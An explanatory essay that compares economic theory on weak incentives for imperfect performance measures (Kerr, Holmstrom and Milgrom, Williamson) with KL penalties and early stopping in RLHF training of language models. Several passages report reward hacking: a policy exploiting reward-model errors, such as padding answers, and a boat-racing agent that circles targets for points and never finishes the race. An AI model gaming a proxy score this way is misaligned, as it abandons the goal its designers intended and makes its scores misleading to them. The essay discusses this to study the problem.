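# Weak incentives for distorted measures: multitask agency theory compared with KL penalties, early stopping and mild optimization

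## The shared problem: rewarding something that can be measured only in part

Multitask agency theory is a branch of economics about how to pay people whose jobs have several parts when the employer can measure only some of them. Its central result, from 1991, is that incentives tied to the measurable parts should often be weak, and that sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage. Engineers who train AI language models face a similar problem, because they reward a model for a score that they know is an imperfect stand-in for what they want. Over the past decade they have found several ways to limit how far training optimizes that score. Many penalize the model for moving far from an earlier version of itself, as measured by KL divergence. Some stop training early. In a smaller literature on "mild optimization", researchers look for designs that pursue an objective without maximizing it.

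### A teacher paid by test scores

A school district wants children to read and calculate, but also to write clearly, argue a point and think for themselves. It cannot observe every classroom, but it has standardized test scores, and people sometimes propose paying teachers more when the scores go up.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's (1991) opening example in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* was a proposal, controversial at the time, to base teachers' pay on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder and to care more about how their students did. Opponents expected teachers to give up activities that build curiosity, creative thinking and good expression, and to spend the time on the narrow skills that the tests cover. The opponents said a fixed wage would be better than pay that depends on the few things a test can measure.

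In the economists' vocabulary the district is the principal, the party who wants something done, and the teacher is the agent, the party who does it and responds to rewards. The well-educated child is the true objective. Call its value V. The test score is the performance measure, or proxy; call it P. If the district pays a salary S plus a bonus of b dollars for every point on the test, then

pay = S + b × P

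and b is the strength of the incentive. Another name for it is the piece rate, from the factory practice of paying workers for each piece they turn out. With b at zero the teacher earns a fixed wage.

An invented example shows the effect of b. Suppose an hour of drilling old exam papers adds three points to the score and one unit to the child's education, while an hour of classroom discussion adds one point and three units. With a bonus of $10 a point, drilling earns the teacher $30 an hour and discussion earns $10. A teacher who believes in discussion might well give up the extra $20. If the bonus rises to $100 a point, choosing discussion means giving up $200 an hour. The test and the teacher's beliefs haven't changed, but the financial incentive to drill is ten times as large.

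Economists use "distortion" to mean the degree to which the actions that raise P differ from those that raise V. Distortion is a property of the measure, here the test, while b is a term in the contract. The district can therefore change b at the next pay round, but writing a less distorted test may take years and may not succeed.

Some actions raise a child's test score without helping the child. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography students answers to questions on the statewide tests, hoping to improve her performance rating.

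A score can also mislead through luck, which Acemoglu, Kremer and Mian (2004) distinguish from distortion in *Incentives in Markets, Firms and Governments*. In their model, a test score is the sum of what the child has learned, what "bad" effort such as rote cramming has added, and chance, including how hard that year's test happened to be. Chance makes the score unreliable, but the teacher cannot influence it. She can inflate the score through bad effort, however, and when the reward for high scores rises, she supplies more of both good and bad effort. The district therefore cannot use the reward to increase good effort alone.

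Economists already had an argument for weak incentives based on risk. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' popular account of that year's economics prize, explains that performance pay makes employees bear risk, so the harder it is to trace results to effort, the more of their pay should come as salary. The multitask argument does not depend on risk. It would apply even to a teacher who did not mind risk and whose students took a test with no luck in it, as long as the test left something out. According to this argument, a fixed salary leads to a more balanced division of effort between what the test covers and what it omits.

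A fixed salary offers no reward for extra work, though, so the case for it depends on teachers teaching reasonably well without a bonus. Economists therefore compare pay schemes by their surplus, which is the value produced minus the money needed to compensate the agent for her effort and risk. A scheme that removes the temptation to drill but also leads teachers to work less may produce a smaller surplus than the bonus did.

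### High-powered and low-powered incentives

Economists call an incentive high-powered when the agent's income depends heavily on results, and low-powered when it depends on them little or not at all. The terms come from the economist Oliver Williamson, who asked in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) why a single giant firm does not organize all production. Such a firm could seemingly let its divisions run exactly as independent businesses do, step in only where coordination helps, and so never do worse than those businesses would.

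Williamson's answer is about incentives. An independent business owner has high-powered incentives, in his sense, because she keeps net revenue that depends on her own efforts. Incentives inside firms are typically low-powered. His example of a low-powered incentive in a market is the cost-plus contract, under which the buyer reimburses the supplier's costs and adds a margin. Suppose a manufacturer buys a small supplier, keeps the former owner on as manager, and promises him the division's net revenue to preserve his drive. He still gains from every dollar he saves, but he no longer owns the machines. Williamson expects him to run them hard, put off maintenance and leave the repairs to his successor. The manager also worries, because the new owner controls the accounts and can shrink the division's reported revenue by changing internal prices. Both sides end up preferring a salary, with supervision.

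This example has the same structure as the one about the teacher. Net revenue accurately measures the money made this year but leaves out the wear on the machines. While the manager owned the machines, he bore the loss from wear himself, so the omission did no harm.

Williamson treated the move to salaries as a loss that firms accept because the alternative is worse. Tadelis and Williamson (2012), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, put more weight on the benefit. They argue that firms choose low-powered incentives deliberately, because a manager with little at stake in his own division's profits will cooperate when the firm needs to change course. They also measure the strength of an incentive by the share of production costs that the supplier bears. The share is one when the supplier works for a fixed price and keeps whatever it saves, and zero when the buyer pays all the costs. In their account,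 weak incentives usually come with strong administrative control, because someone has to direct the work if pay no longer does.

The contrast turns up in ordinary jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention the freelance writer who earns so much a word and the staff reporter on the same publication who draws a fixed wage. It can also be hard to keep incentives low-powered once somebody has decided that they should be. Acemoglu and his co-authors argue that competition pushes schools and other employers to reward whatever makes a worker look good, and that in some circumstances only a government can credibly promise not to. (The rewards in their model come through a teacher's reputation and later wages, with no explicit bonus.)

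### Training a model on a learned score

A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns probabilities to the possible answers and draws one at random according to them, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The rule that sets those probabilities is the model's policy.

By the time reward training starts, the model has usually learned from a great deal of text and then from examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). It can already respond sensibly, but the engineers want better answers, and nobody can write down a formula for "better". So they ask people to compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The engineers collect many of these choices and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher score than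 the rejected one. After enough pairs, the reward model can score answers that no person has read.

The policy produces answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. These steps then repeat. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

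The score, like the test result, is a proxy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of the method, calls the learned reward a surrogate objective and warns that the policy may exploit its weaknesses instead of improving. If the judges slightly preferred long answers and the reward model learned that preference, padding would raise the score, and training would make padded answers more common whether or not they helped anyone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes how training, if pushed far enough, can collapse onto a narrow set of answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. Overoptimization is the stage at which further gains on the proxy lower the true objective.

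The problem is older than language models. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a system that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing video game, with the game's points as its reward. The system learned to score highly by circling a group of targets, and it never finished the race.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

One common remedy is to keep the model near its starting point. Engineers save a copy of the model from before reward training, often the supervised fine-tuned version, and call it the reference policy. During training, they subtract from the reward a penalty of β for each unit of departure from this policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The reference policy was not trained against that reward model, so it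 has not learned to exploit those errors.

The unit of departure comes from KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Take a prompt with only two possible answers, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of one half. After some training the policy gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. For each answer, divide the new probability by the old one and take the natural logarithm; then weight the result by the new probability and add up:

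0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

The policy has moved about 0.37 nats. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, roughly 1.44 bits. A policy that had not moved would score zero, and one that gave A a probability of 1 would score 0.69.

If the reference policy had given A a probability of only 0.01, reaching the same 90/10 split would have taken about 3.8 nats, ten times as much. The penalty is therefore small for making a familiar answer more common and large for making a rare one dominant. It is infinite for an answer that the reference policy could never have produced, which rules that answer out. The penalty doesn't measure whether A is the better answer, so a real improvement and a trick that fools the reward model are penalized equally if they shift the probabilities equally.

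KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense, because it depends on direction. It is 0.37 nats going from 50/50 to 90/10 and 0.51 nats going back. A real language model has too many possible answers to list, so engineers estimate the divergence by sampling answers from the model in training and comparing the probabilities that the two policies assign to them.

The penalty is no longer universal. In *Lecture 10*, part of a course on training language models, Lambert reports that several recent recipes for reasoning models and for models that use software tools omit it, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Many of these systems learn from rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Lambert considers such rewards much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. Developers also dropped the penalty because it slowed learning.

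### How hard to push

Districts rewrite flawed tests, and AI developers collect more judgments and train new reward models. But this takes time, and the next measure will also leave something out. Meanwhile, the district has to set a bonus, and the engineers have to set a penalty or decide when to stop optimizing. Both have to decide how strongly to encourage high scores on a flawed measure that they can't fix right away.

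Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a computer scientist and a legal scholar, propose that the gap between the reward a designer specifies and what people value is a counterpart of the principal-agent problem in economics. If the parallel is extended to the strength of rewards, the designer is the principal, the model is the agent, and the learned score is the performance measure. A KL penalty, early stopping or a mild objective then corresponds to a low piece rate.

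## 1975: Kerr on rewarding A while hoping for B

Steven Kerr, a management scholar, gave the problem its best-known name in his 1975 article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, published in the *Academy of Management Journal* sixteen years before Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Kerr (1995) revised the article for executives under the same title, keeping most of the argument and many of the examples.

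Kerr starts from the premise that people find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, or pretend to, often neglecting everything else. A is the behavior that earns the reward, and B is the behavior that the person giving the reward wanted. The article has no formal model. Kerr collects cases from public life, adds two from companies, and asks why people so commonly reward A while hoping for B.

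### Soldiers, doctors and professors

Armies hope that soldiers will obey dangerous orders, while most soldiers at the front want to get home alive. In the Second World War, American soldiers went home when the war was won, so obeying orders helped them get home sooner. In Vietnam they went home when their tour of duty ended, whether or not the army was winning. A soldier who refused orders there was also more likely to be sent to rest than to be punished. Kerr concludes that the army in Vietnam rewarded soldiers for disobeying orders while hoping they would obey.

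Kerr admits to some oversimplification, and the two wars differed in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of one rule. But it does show what he thought the fault was, since going home alive was worth as much to a soldier in 1968 as in 1944, and only the condition for going home had changed.

Patients hope that doctors will avoid both calling a healthy person sick and calling a sick person healthy. A doctor who misses an illness risks guilt, embarrassment and a malpractice suit. Treating a healthy person carries much less risk and brings in income from a patient who is unlikely to die. Kerr argues that these rewards favor overdiagnosis.

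Universities hope for good teaching but reward professors almost entirely for research. Teaching prizes are few and small, and bad teaching seldom has consequences. Publications also help a professor get a job elsewhere, while good teaching is harder to document. Similarly, grades count more than knowledge in admissions and hiring, so some students buy term papers or cheat.

Kerr uses the word "folly" for two different situations. A university wants research, and might get less if it rewarded research less. But a government that hopes for thrift while basing next year's budget on this year's spending is rewarding something it doesn't want at all, and could stop without losing anything useful.

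### A manufacturer and an insurance firm

The first of Kerr's two companies, which appears only in the 1975 version, made industrial goods in the American Midwest. Its managers were unhappy with how employees behaved. Kerr interviewed many employees and gave a questionnaire to everyone at work on the day of the survey, in plants and offices in the United States and Canada. He collected the anonymous forms himself. The questionnaire listed actions, and employees rated on a seven-point scale how much approval or disapproval they would expect for each.

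Managers in one division had complained of caution and flattery among lower-level employees. About a third of those employees said that agreeing with the boss, going along with the majority and staying on everyone's good side would bring approval. Kerr thought management was getting the behavior its subordinates believed it rewarded.

This is modest evidence. The survey recorded what employees expected, which may differ from what managers rewarded. Kerr had no scores from other companies for comparison, and he did not observe what happened when rewards changed. In a postscript to the 1995 version, he explains that reviewers disliked the tone of the original manuscript and that he added data as part of a compromise to get it published.

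The second company was a large insurer in the eastern United States. Its group health division wanted to pay surgical claims accurately, and it measured accuracy by counting returned checks and letters of complaint. Policyholders complained when they received too little but usually kept quiet when they received too much. Doctors' statements often left unclear which of two operations a patient had had. Writing to ask took time, and the firm also tracked the percentage of claims paid within two days. New employees soon learned the unwritten rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

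The firm's annual raises added a second problem. At most two workers in each section could be rated "outstanding" and get 5 percent. Nearly everyone else got 4 percent, and people whose negligence might have cost them their jobs elsewhere got 3. But anyone who was absent or late three times in six months lost the whole raise. Workers therefore had four or five percentage points at stake in turning up on time, but only one in doing excellent work. Kerr writes that the firm hoped for performance but rewarded attendance, and got attendance.

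He describes no survey at the insurer and gives no count of overpaid claims. He explains how the insurer's rules could lead to overpayment, but not how much money was lost.

### Why such systems last, and Kerr's remedies

Kerr offers four reasons why these systems are so common. Managers like simple, quantifiable standards. These may work in highly predictable jobs, but in other jobs the measure tends to become the goal. Managers also overemphasize behavior that is easy to see. A basketball player's points are more visible than his passes, and team-building and creativity may go unrewarded because they are hard to observe. Some managers are hypocrites who want the behavior they reward. And some put fairness or morality ahead of efficiency. Kerr's example is the tour of duty in Vietnam, since keeping the same men in combat until the war ended would have spread the risks less fairly.

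In 1975 Kerr considered three remedies. An organization could try to hire only people who already shared its goals, or it could train employees to share them. He doubted that either would work reliably and preferred the third, changing the reward system. He advised managers to start by finding out what behavior their organization currently rewards, and expected that many would be surprised. They should then arrange for rewards to support the behavior they want. He ended with the idea, from behaviorist psychology, that "no one needs goodness" where rewards are sufficient.

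The 1995 version drops the manufacturer, the cases about orphanages and pollution, and the discussion of hiring and training. It replaces the survey results with a table of common follies, such as hoping for teamwork while rewarding individual effort. Kerr also added newer examples, including one from Broward County, Florida, where court-appointed psychiatrists earned $325 for finding an elderly or disabled person incompetent and $125 for a finding of competence. Of 598 cases completed in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. Kerr suggests that the fees explain this, but he gives no rate from a county with equal fees for both findings, and most people who reach such hearings may be incapacitated.

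### Did Kerr advise weaker rewards?

Economists often cite Kerr alongside advice to keep incentives weak. In his Nobel lecture, Holmstrom (2018) says that firms should typically avoid high-powered incentives and should sometimes not use performance pay at all. He then discusses Wells Fargo, the American bank where some managers sold phony accounts to raise their bonuses, and says that Kerr's article could have served as a warning. The article warns against rewarding the wrong thing, but it does not recommend smaller bonuses.

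Kerr proposes changing what earns the reward. In the notation used here, he wants a better P and says little about b. Williamson uses the cost-plus contract as an example of a low-powered incentive, while Kerr calls it a clear-cut case of a fouled-up reward system, because a supplier who spends more gets paid more.

Kerr noticed that weak rewards can make a bad measure less harmful. At the insurer, an error cost an employee at most one percent of salary, so employees tended to ignore the unwritten rule about paying doubtful claims. In 1975 Kerr wrote that the raises partly neutralized the faulty measure. The 1995 version describes the same raises as making the situation "even worse", although it still reports that employees ignored the rule.

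A few years later, in *Organizational Rewards*, Kerr described one of the world's largest insurance companies, which had poor performance measures and gave its best workers raises only slightly larger than those of its worst. The measures did little damage because little depended on them. Then the company made its rewards more attractive without improving the measures, and employees began to compete destructively and manipulate the numbers. The story is an anecdote without figures, but it illustrates the change studied in multitask theory, in which the incentive strength b rises while the performance measure P stays the same.

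Kerr concludes that the company did things in the wrong order, whereas an economist might conclude that it should have left the rewards small. His rule is to define the desired outcome, then measure it, then reward it. He compares measurement to a pedestal that must carry more weight as rewards become more attractive. On this view, small rewards are at most a temporary precaution until better measures are ready. He also thinks most rewards are already too small. He says it typically takes 12 to 15 percent on top of base pay to get people to do what they otherwise wouldn't, and that in most corporations barely half that share depends on performance.

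Two exceptions in the article come closer to the economists' advice. Kerr recommends publicizing rewards because publicity makes them more powerful, but allows that a firm with unreliable measures may prefer to keep its rewards quiet. He also describes a consumer products company that replaced individual sales commissions with equal shares in a commission based on the whole branch's sales. A salesperson then gained less from each of her own sales, but for the first time had a reason to help weaker colleagues. Kerr thinks the new system may prove better, and he presents it as a departure from his principles.

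The underlying disagreement is about measurement. Kerr holds that an organization can measure anything it can define, and can reward anything it can measure. He reports that General Electric, where he worked, found ways to measure even "empowerment" once it had decided what the word meant. The case for weak incentives assumes instead that any measure will miss some valuable part of the job, however carefully anyone defines the job.

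The economists who later built formal models knew Kerr's work well and took from it the diagnosis that organizations often reward A while hoping for B. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy recall in *From Incentives to Control to Adaptation* that they had absorbed his article by 1991 and opened a 1994 paper with similar examples. Gibbons (1998) describes newer models of performance measurement in *Incentives in Organizations* as sharpening Kerr's argument.

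### Replies to Kerr

Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply to Kerr that organizations often have to serve contradictory goals. A police department's official goal may be to fight crime while its officers spend much of their time on something closer to social work, and rewarding only the official goal would hurt both the officers and the public. A government cleaning up pollution may need to support a dirty factory for a while. Some employees answer to two managers whose demands will never fully agree. Boettger and Greer would rather teach people to handle such conflicts than expect the reward system to remove them, and they reject Kerr's hope of an organization in which no one needs to be good.

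Kerr's remedy has also drawn criticism for leading managers to expect too much from pay. Manzoni (2008), in *On the folly of hoping for A*, says that research on accounting and management control took up Kerr's call for alignment but gradually reduced the reward system to incentive pay, and came to treat measuring and paying for a behavior as enough to produce it. He argues that organizations influence behavior in other ways too, and that rewards always involve some subjective judgment. He also reviews work in economics and psychology suggesting that intense incentive alignment may be self-fulfilling and hence counterproductive. For instance, if a company assumes its staff will work only for bonuses, they might come to do so. This objection is partly about the strength of incentives, and it would apply even if the measure were good.

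The economist Wendelin Schnedler questioned whether the best measure always matches the employer's priorities. He titled an early version of his analysis *On the Prudence of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*. In the published article, *When Is It Foolish to Reward for A While Benefiting from B?* (2008), he concludes that the best measure leans toward tasks the agent finds easy.

The mathematics is in a working paper, Schnedler's *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics, and the Trade-Off* (2006). Suppose an agent puts effort e₁ into one task and e₂ into another. Leaving out chance effects on value, which don't alter the result, the value to the principal and the performance measure are

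V = v₁e₁ + v₂e₂

P = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + noise

The agent earns S + b × P. The measure is aligned if it weights the two tasks in the same proportion as the principal values them, so that p₁/p₂ = v₁/v₂. Effort costs the agent (c/2)e₁² + (1/2)e₂², which makes the first task harder when c is greater than 1. The agent also dislikes risk, to a degree r. To make the comparison fair, Schnedler considers only measures with the same signal-to-noise ratio ρ, defined as p₁² + p₂² divided by the variance of the noise. Among these, the measure that produces the largest surplus has

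p₁/p₂ = (v₁/v₂) × (ρ + r)/(ρ + cr)

If the tasks are equally hard, c is 1, so the last fraction is 1 and the aligned measure is best. If the first task is harder, the fraction is below 1 and the best measure gives that task less weight than its value would suggest. This result depends on the agent's dislike of risk, because when r is zero the fraction is 1 however hard the task is.

In an invented case, the first task is three times as valuable as the second (v₁ = 3, v₂ = 1) and five times as costly (c = 5), and r and ρ both equal 1. The fraction is then one third, so the best measure weights the two tasks equally. With b set at its best level for each measure, the surplus is about 0.31 under the aligned measure and 0.40 under the equal-weight one. Effort on the hard task falls from 0.13 to 0.10, but effort on the easy task rises from 0.22 to 0.50. The principal has to compensate the agent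 for the risk in her pay, and rewarding the easy task produces more effort for the same risk.

An employer would find this hard to apply because it requires knowing how difficult the agent finds each task, and the agent has good reason to misstate that, as Schnedler points out. The result also supports less than his early title suggests. When effort on one task doesn't change how hard the other is, as in this example, the formula gives no weight to a task with no value. It can justify a measure that favors the easier of two useful tasks, but would not justify the insurer's measure, which encouraged employees to overpay claims.

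## 1991: Holmström and Milgrom's case for weak or no incentives

By the 1980s economists had a standard model of performance pay, and it predicted far more performance pay than firms used. In its simplest form an agent has one task and dislikes risk. Her measured performance P equals her effort plus some noise, and the principal pays her S + b × P. If each unit of effort is worth a dollar to the principal, the best incentive strength, as Holmström explains in *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), his Nobel lecture, is

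b = 1 / (1 + rσ²c)

Here r is the agent's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the noise, and c is the rate at which the marginal cost of effort rises. As the argument from risk implies, b is smaller when the measure is noisier. But b never reaches zero, and with an exact measure it is 1, so the agent keeps the full value of any extra work.

Incentive models imply that a firm should tie pay strongly to results if it can measure output reasonably well and its workers respond to money. Most employees nonetheless receive fixed pay. Holmström and Milgrom give the example of home remodeling. Builders often finish late, which can badly disrupt a household. Commercial construction contracts commonly include incentives for finishing on time, and homeowners could easily write such a clause too, but they seldom do. Holmström and Milgrom count the rarity of incentive clauses among the "most puzzling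 and troubling failures" of incentive models. They look for the explanation in the parts of a builder's job that a homeowner cannot measure.

### From effort to surplus

In their model the agent chooses how much effort (e₁, e₂ and so on) to put into each of several tasks. Together these efforts have a private cost to her, C, expressed in money, and produce a value V for the principal. The principal may be unable to observe V, but he observes one or more performance measures, each of which is a function of the efforts plus normally distributed noise. With a single measure, pay is again S + b × P.

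The agent would give up some average pay to avoid uncertainty. Under the model's assumptions about her attitude to risk, she would give up ½rb²σ², which economists call the risk premium. It depends on the square of b, so doubling the incentive makes it four times as large. The two parties' payoffs are then

agent: S + b × (average P) − C − ½rb²σ²

principal: V − S − b × (average P)

Adding them gives the surplus:

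V − C − ½rb²σ²

Pay cancels out of the surplus, so the salary S only determines how the two parties divide it. The size of the surplus still depends on b, through the risk premium and the efforts the agent chooses. The principal chooses the b that maximizes the surplus, given that the agent will choose the efforts that maximize b × (average P) − C.

Restricting pay to a straight line looks arbitrary, and James Mirrlees had given theorists a reason to worry about it. He had shown that, in a one-task model with normally distributed noise, a principal can do almost as well as if he could observe effort. The principal pays a flat wage and threatens a drastic punishment for results so bad that a diligent agent would hardly ever produce them. No employer pays people this way. Holmström traces the problem to the assumption that the agent chooses her effort once and learns nothing along the way.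 A salesperson with a monthly target can see her running total, and she may hold back sales until next month if she has already met the target or has no hope of meeting it. A constant commission gives her no reason to do this, since every sale earns the same.

In 1987, Holmström and Milgrom modelled an agent who watches her results accumulate and can adjust her effort at every moment. The best contract was linear in the final total, and the agent's best response was to work at a constant rate. A simpler model, in which the agent chooses her effort once and pay is linear, has the same solution. They consider it most suitable for pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, and admit that they apply it beyond that.

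### One task measured, one not

The teacher from the opening section now has two tasks, teaching basic skills (e₁) and higher-order thinking (e₂). The test covers only basic skills, so P = e₁ + noise. One more unit of e₁ raises V by B₁, and one more unit of e₂ raises it by B₂.

C₁₁ is the rate at which the teacher's marginal cost of teaching basic skills rises as she does more of it, and C₂₂ is the same for higher-order thinking. C₁₂ is the amount by which an extra unit of one raises the marginal cost of the other. If the two tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and economists call the tasks substitutes. If preparing one kind of lesson makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the tasks are complements.

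The teacher increases e₁ until its marginal cost equals b. Nobody pays her for e₂, so she increases that only until its marginal cost is zero. The model assumes she does some of it unpaid, which matters later. If the district raises the bonus and she does one more unit of basic skills, the marginal cost of higher-order thinking goes up by C₁₂. She then cuts that task by C₁₂/C₂₂ units to bring its marginal cost back to zero. The district gains B₁ and loses B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂.

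Her cutback on the second task also makes the first one easier to expand. Once she has adjusted, the marginal cost of e₁ rises by only C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂ per unit. Call this amount D, so that a bonus one dollar larger produces 1/D more units. At the margin each unit costs her b. A small increase in the bonus therefore adds (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ − b)/D to the surplus through her work, and takes away rσ²b through risk. The best b makes these equal:

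b = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

The numerator is the value of an extra unit of the measured task minus the harm to the unmeasured one. The denominator is the risk adjustment from the one-task formula, with D in place of c. If the tasks don't affect each other, C₁₂ is zero, and the expression reduces to the one-task formula when B₁ is one.

The results below set B₁, C₁₁, C₂₂ and rσ² all equal to 1.

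| How the tasks interact | B₂ | C₁₂ | Best b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No interaction | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Substitutes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Complements | 1 | −0.5 | 0.86 |
| Substitutes, unmeasured task worth twice as much | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the last case, each unit of basic skills displaces half a unit of something twice as valuable, so the numerator is zero. The district should therefore pay a fixed wage even if the test measures basic skills without error, because σ² appears only in the denominator.

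If B₂ were 3, the formula would give b = −0.29, a penalty for high scores. The teacher could then lower the scores, for instance by telling students to leave questions blank. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that when agents can lower a measure at no cost to themselves, the principal can do no better than setting b to zero. This is one way their theory leads to fixed wages for work that the employer values and can measure perfectly.

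Ignoring the second task when setting the bonus can forfeit much of the possible gain in surplus. In the substitutes case with B₂ = 1, quadratic costs and constant marginal values, the best bonus of 0.29 raises the surplus by 0.095 compared with a fixed wage. A district that used the one-task formula would set b at 0.50 and gain only 0.042. A bonus above about 0.57 does worse than no bonus.

The conclusion reverses when the tasks are complements. If drilling grammar makes it easier to teach essay writing, a bonus for grammar scores also produces better essays, and the right bonus is larger than the one-task formula gives. So a gap in the measure does not by itself justify weak incentives. The advice depends on the sign of C₁₂, which someone has to find out for each job.

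The formula depends on how the tasks interact in the teacher's own costs. Grammar and essay writing may also be worth more to a child together than separately, but the formula has no term for that interaction, because the teacher responds to her pay and her costs and has no stake in V. The interaction in value can affect the result only indirectly, by changing B₁ and B₂.

### The home contractor

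Holmstrom and Milgrom use the builder example again for their first proposition, which gives conditions under which the best incentive is exactly zero. Let e₁ be the attention he gives to finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and e₂ his attention to detail, courtesy and helpful advice, which she can't.

They assume that the unmeasured part is essential, so V is zero whenever e₂ is zero, however punctual he is. They also assume that his cost depends only on his total attention, e₁ + e₂, and not on how he divides it. This cost is lowest at some positive amount of work, ē, so he would do that much without any incentive.

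The proof compares three kinds of contract. Under a flat fee, the builder puts in total effort ē. He is indifferent about how to divide it, so he is willing to do as the homeowner asks. The job has a positive value to her, and his pay carries no risk.

If she adds even a small bonus for punctuality, he moves all his hours from careful work to faster work, because the switch raises his pay and takes no extra effort. Then e₂ is zero, and so is V. His cost of effort is no lower than at ē, so the surplus is smaller than under the flat fee.

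A negative b would reward delay, so the builder would spend all of ē on care and none on finishing. But the homeowner could have asked for that division under the flat fee without exposing the builder to any risk, so the best value of b is zero.

The proof doesn't require the builder to dislike risk or the measure to be noisy. The argument also explains why commercial construction is different. The work is more standardized, and commercial buyers can specify and check its quality, so rewarding speed is less dangerous. Holmström and Milgrom mention another possible reason: homeowners often change the design during the work, which would make the original deadline unworkable.

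No real builder would abandon all care for a one-dollar bonus. The model predicts this because it assumes his hours are perfectly interchangeable between tasks. When effort on one task takes less away from the other, as in the teacher's case, the best b is often small but not zero.

A poor measure of quality would help the homeowner only a little. Holmström notes that if hours are interchangeable and quality is essential, she has to reward both tasks at the same rate, because otherwise the builder would do only the better-paid one. The noisy measure then limits the reward for both. Suppose quality has a measure with rσ² = 9, the measure of speed is exact, an extra unit of well-divided work is worth 1, and c is 1. If speed were the only task, the best rate would be b = 1. Because quality also matters, the best rate for both is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, and it approaches zero as the quality measure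 gets noisier.

### How much work people do unpaid

The fixed fee succeeds because the builder works ē even without incentive pay. One-task models usually assume that an agent does nothing without such pay. That assumption doesn't affect the best contract in those models, but it can determine which contract is best in a multitask model.

In an invented example, both tasks are useful on their own, with V = 4√e₁ + 4√e₂, and the agent's cost is ½(e₁ + e₂ − ē)². The employer can measure task 1 exactly but can't measure task 2. With a fixed wage, the agent works ē in total and splits it equally between the tasks, while a bonus makes her work longer but only on task 1.

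| Unpaid effort ē | Surplus, fixed wage | Surplus, best bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 3.8 |

A bonus does harm when the agent already does plenty of work unprompted, because it distorts a good division of effort between the tasks. It helps when she would otherwise do very little, because strong effort on the measured task alone is worth more than weak effort on both. If ē is zero and the unmeasured task is essential, as in the builder's case, neither contract produces anything of value and the homeowner should not hire him.

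The case for a fixed wage is therefore strongest for people who already work reasonably well without a bonus (as a language model's reference policy already gives sensible answers before reward training). Holmström and Milgrom assume that people take some pleasure in working, up to a limit. In his later lecture, Holmström puts more weight on careers. He thinks employees' desire to impress whoever decides their promotions can be strong enough to make bonuses unnecessary.

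Career incentives make the evidence of fixed wages harder to interpret. An employee with b = 0 in her contract may still have a strong incentive to impress her boss, who sees some parts of her work more easily than others. She can then favor the visible parts for the same reason that she would favor the measured parts if she were paid a bonus. Holmström suggests that firms use seniority in setting pay and promotions partly to weaken such incentives.

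The builder's case gives no guidance if the tasks are complements. In the article's later models, all activities compete equally for the agent's attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom list this assumption as a caveat and say that these models can't deal with complementary tasks. Field tests are needed to determine whether the tasks in real jobs mostly compete.

### Employees and independent contractors

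Holmström and Milgrom's second proposition explains why independent contractors typically face stronger incentives than employees. It starts from ownership, as does Williamson's story of the manager who wears out machines he no longer owns.

Suppose a driver makes deliveries and looks after a van. Her effort on deliveries, e₁, brings in receipts R(e₁), which the company can count. Her effort on the van, e₂, changes its value by K(e₂), which has no good measure, since accountants mostly value equipment at its original cost less a fixed schedule of depreciation. Whoever owns the van gains or loses K, plus a random amount. As before, the driver's cost depends on her total effort, which is ē without incentives. The proposition also requires that ē, when well divided between the tasks, produce at least as much surplus as the best that either task could produce alone.

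If the company owns the van, the driver is an employee. Any bonus for deliveries leads her to neglect the van, so the best contract has b = 0. Without a bonus, she divides her effort as the company asks and bears no risk.

If the driver owns the van, she already has an incentive to maintain its value. Without a reward for deliveries, she would look after the van and leave the parcels undelivered, so the contract needs a positive b to balance her incentive as an owner. But she now bears two risks, one from her measured deliveries and one from the van's value. Together they cost ½r(b²σ² + σ²ᴋ), where σ²ᴋ is the variance of the random part of the van's value.

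If neither is noisy, b = 1 makes her weigh both tasks as the two parties jointly would, and contracting is better than employment. As her dislike of risk or either variance grows, the surplus from contracting falls while that from employment stays the same, so beyond some point the company should own the van and pay the driver a wage.

The employee's zero commission again follows from the assumption that hours are interchangeable. With a more general quadratic cost, an employee may earn some commission, but always less than a contractor would. Both versions predict that incentives will jump when ownership changes hands, even if the work stays the same.

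Like Williamson's manager before he sold his machines, the owner-driver pays for the damage that the delivery count omits. She can therefore safely be given strong incentives, even though the delivery count measures her work no better than it measures an employee's.

### Salespeople and restaurant managers

Holmström and Milgrom cite as evidence earlier studies of how electronics firms organize their sales. Some firms used salaried salespeople in one district and independent representatives in another. The representatives earned only commission and could also sell other manufacturers' products, while the employees earned fixed wages and could not.

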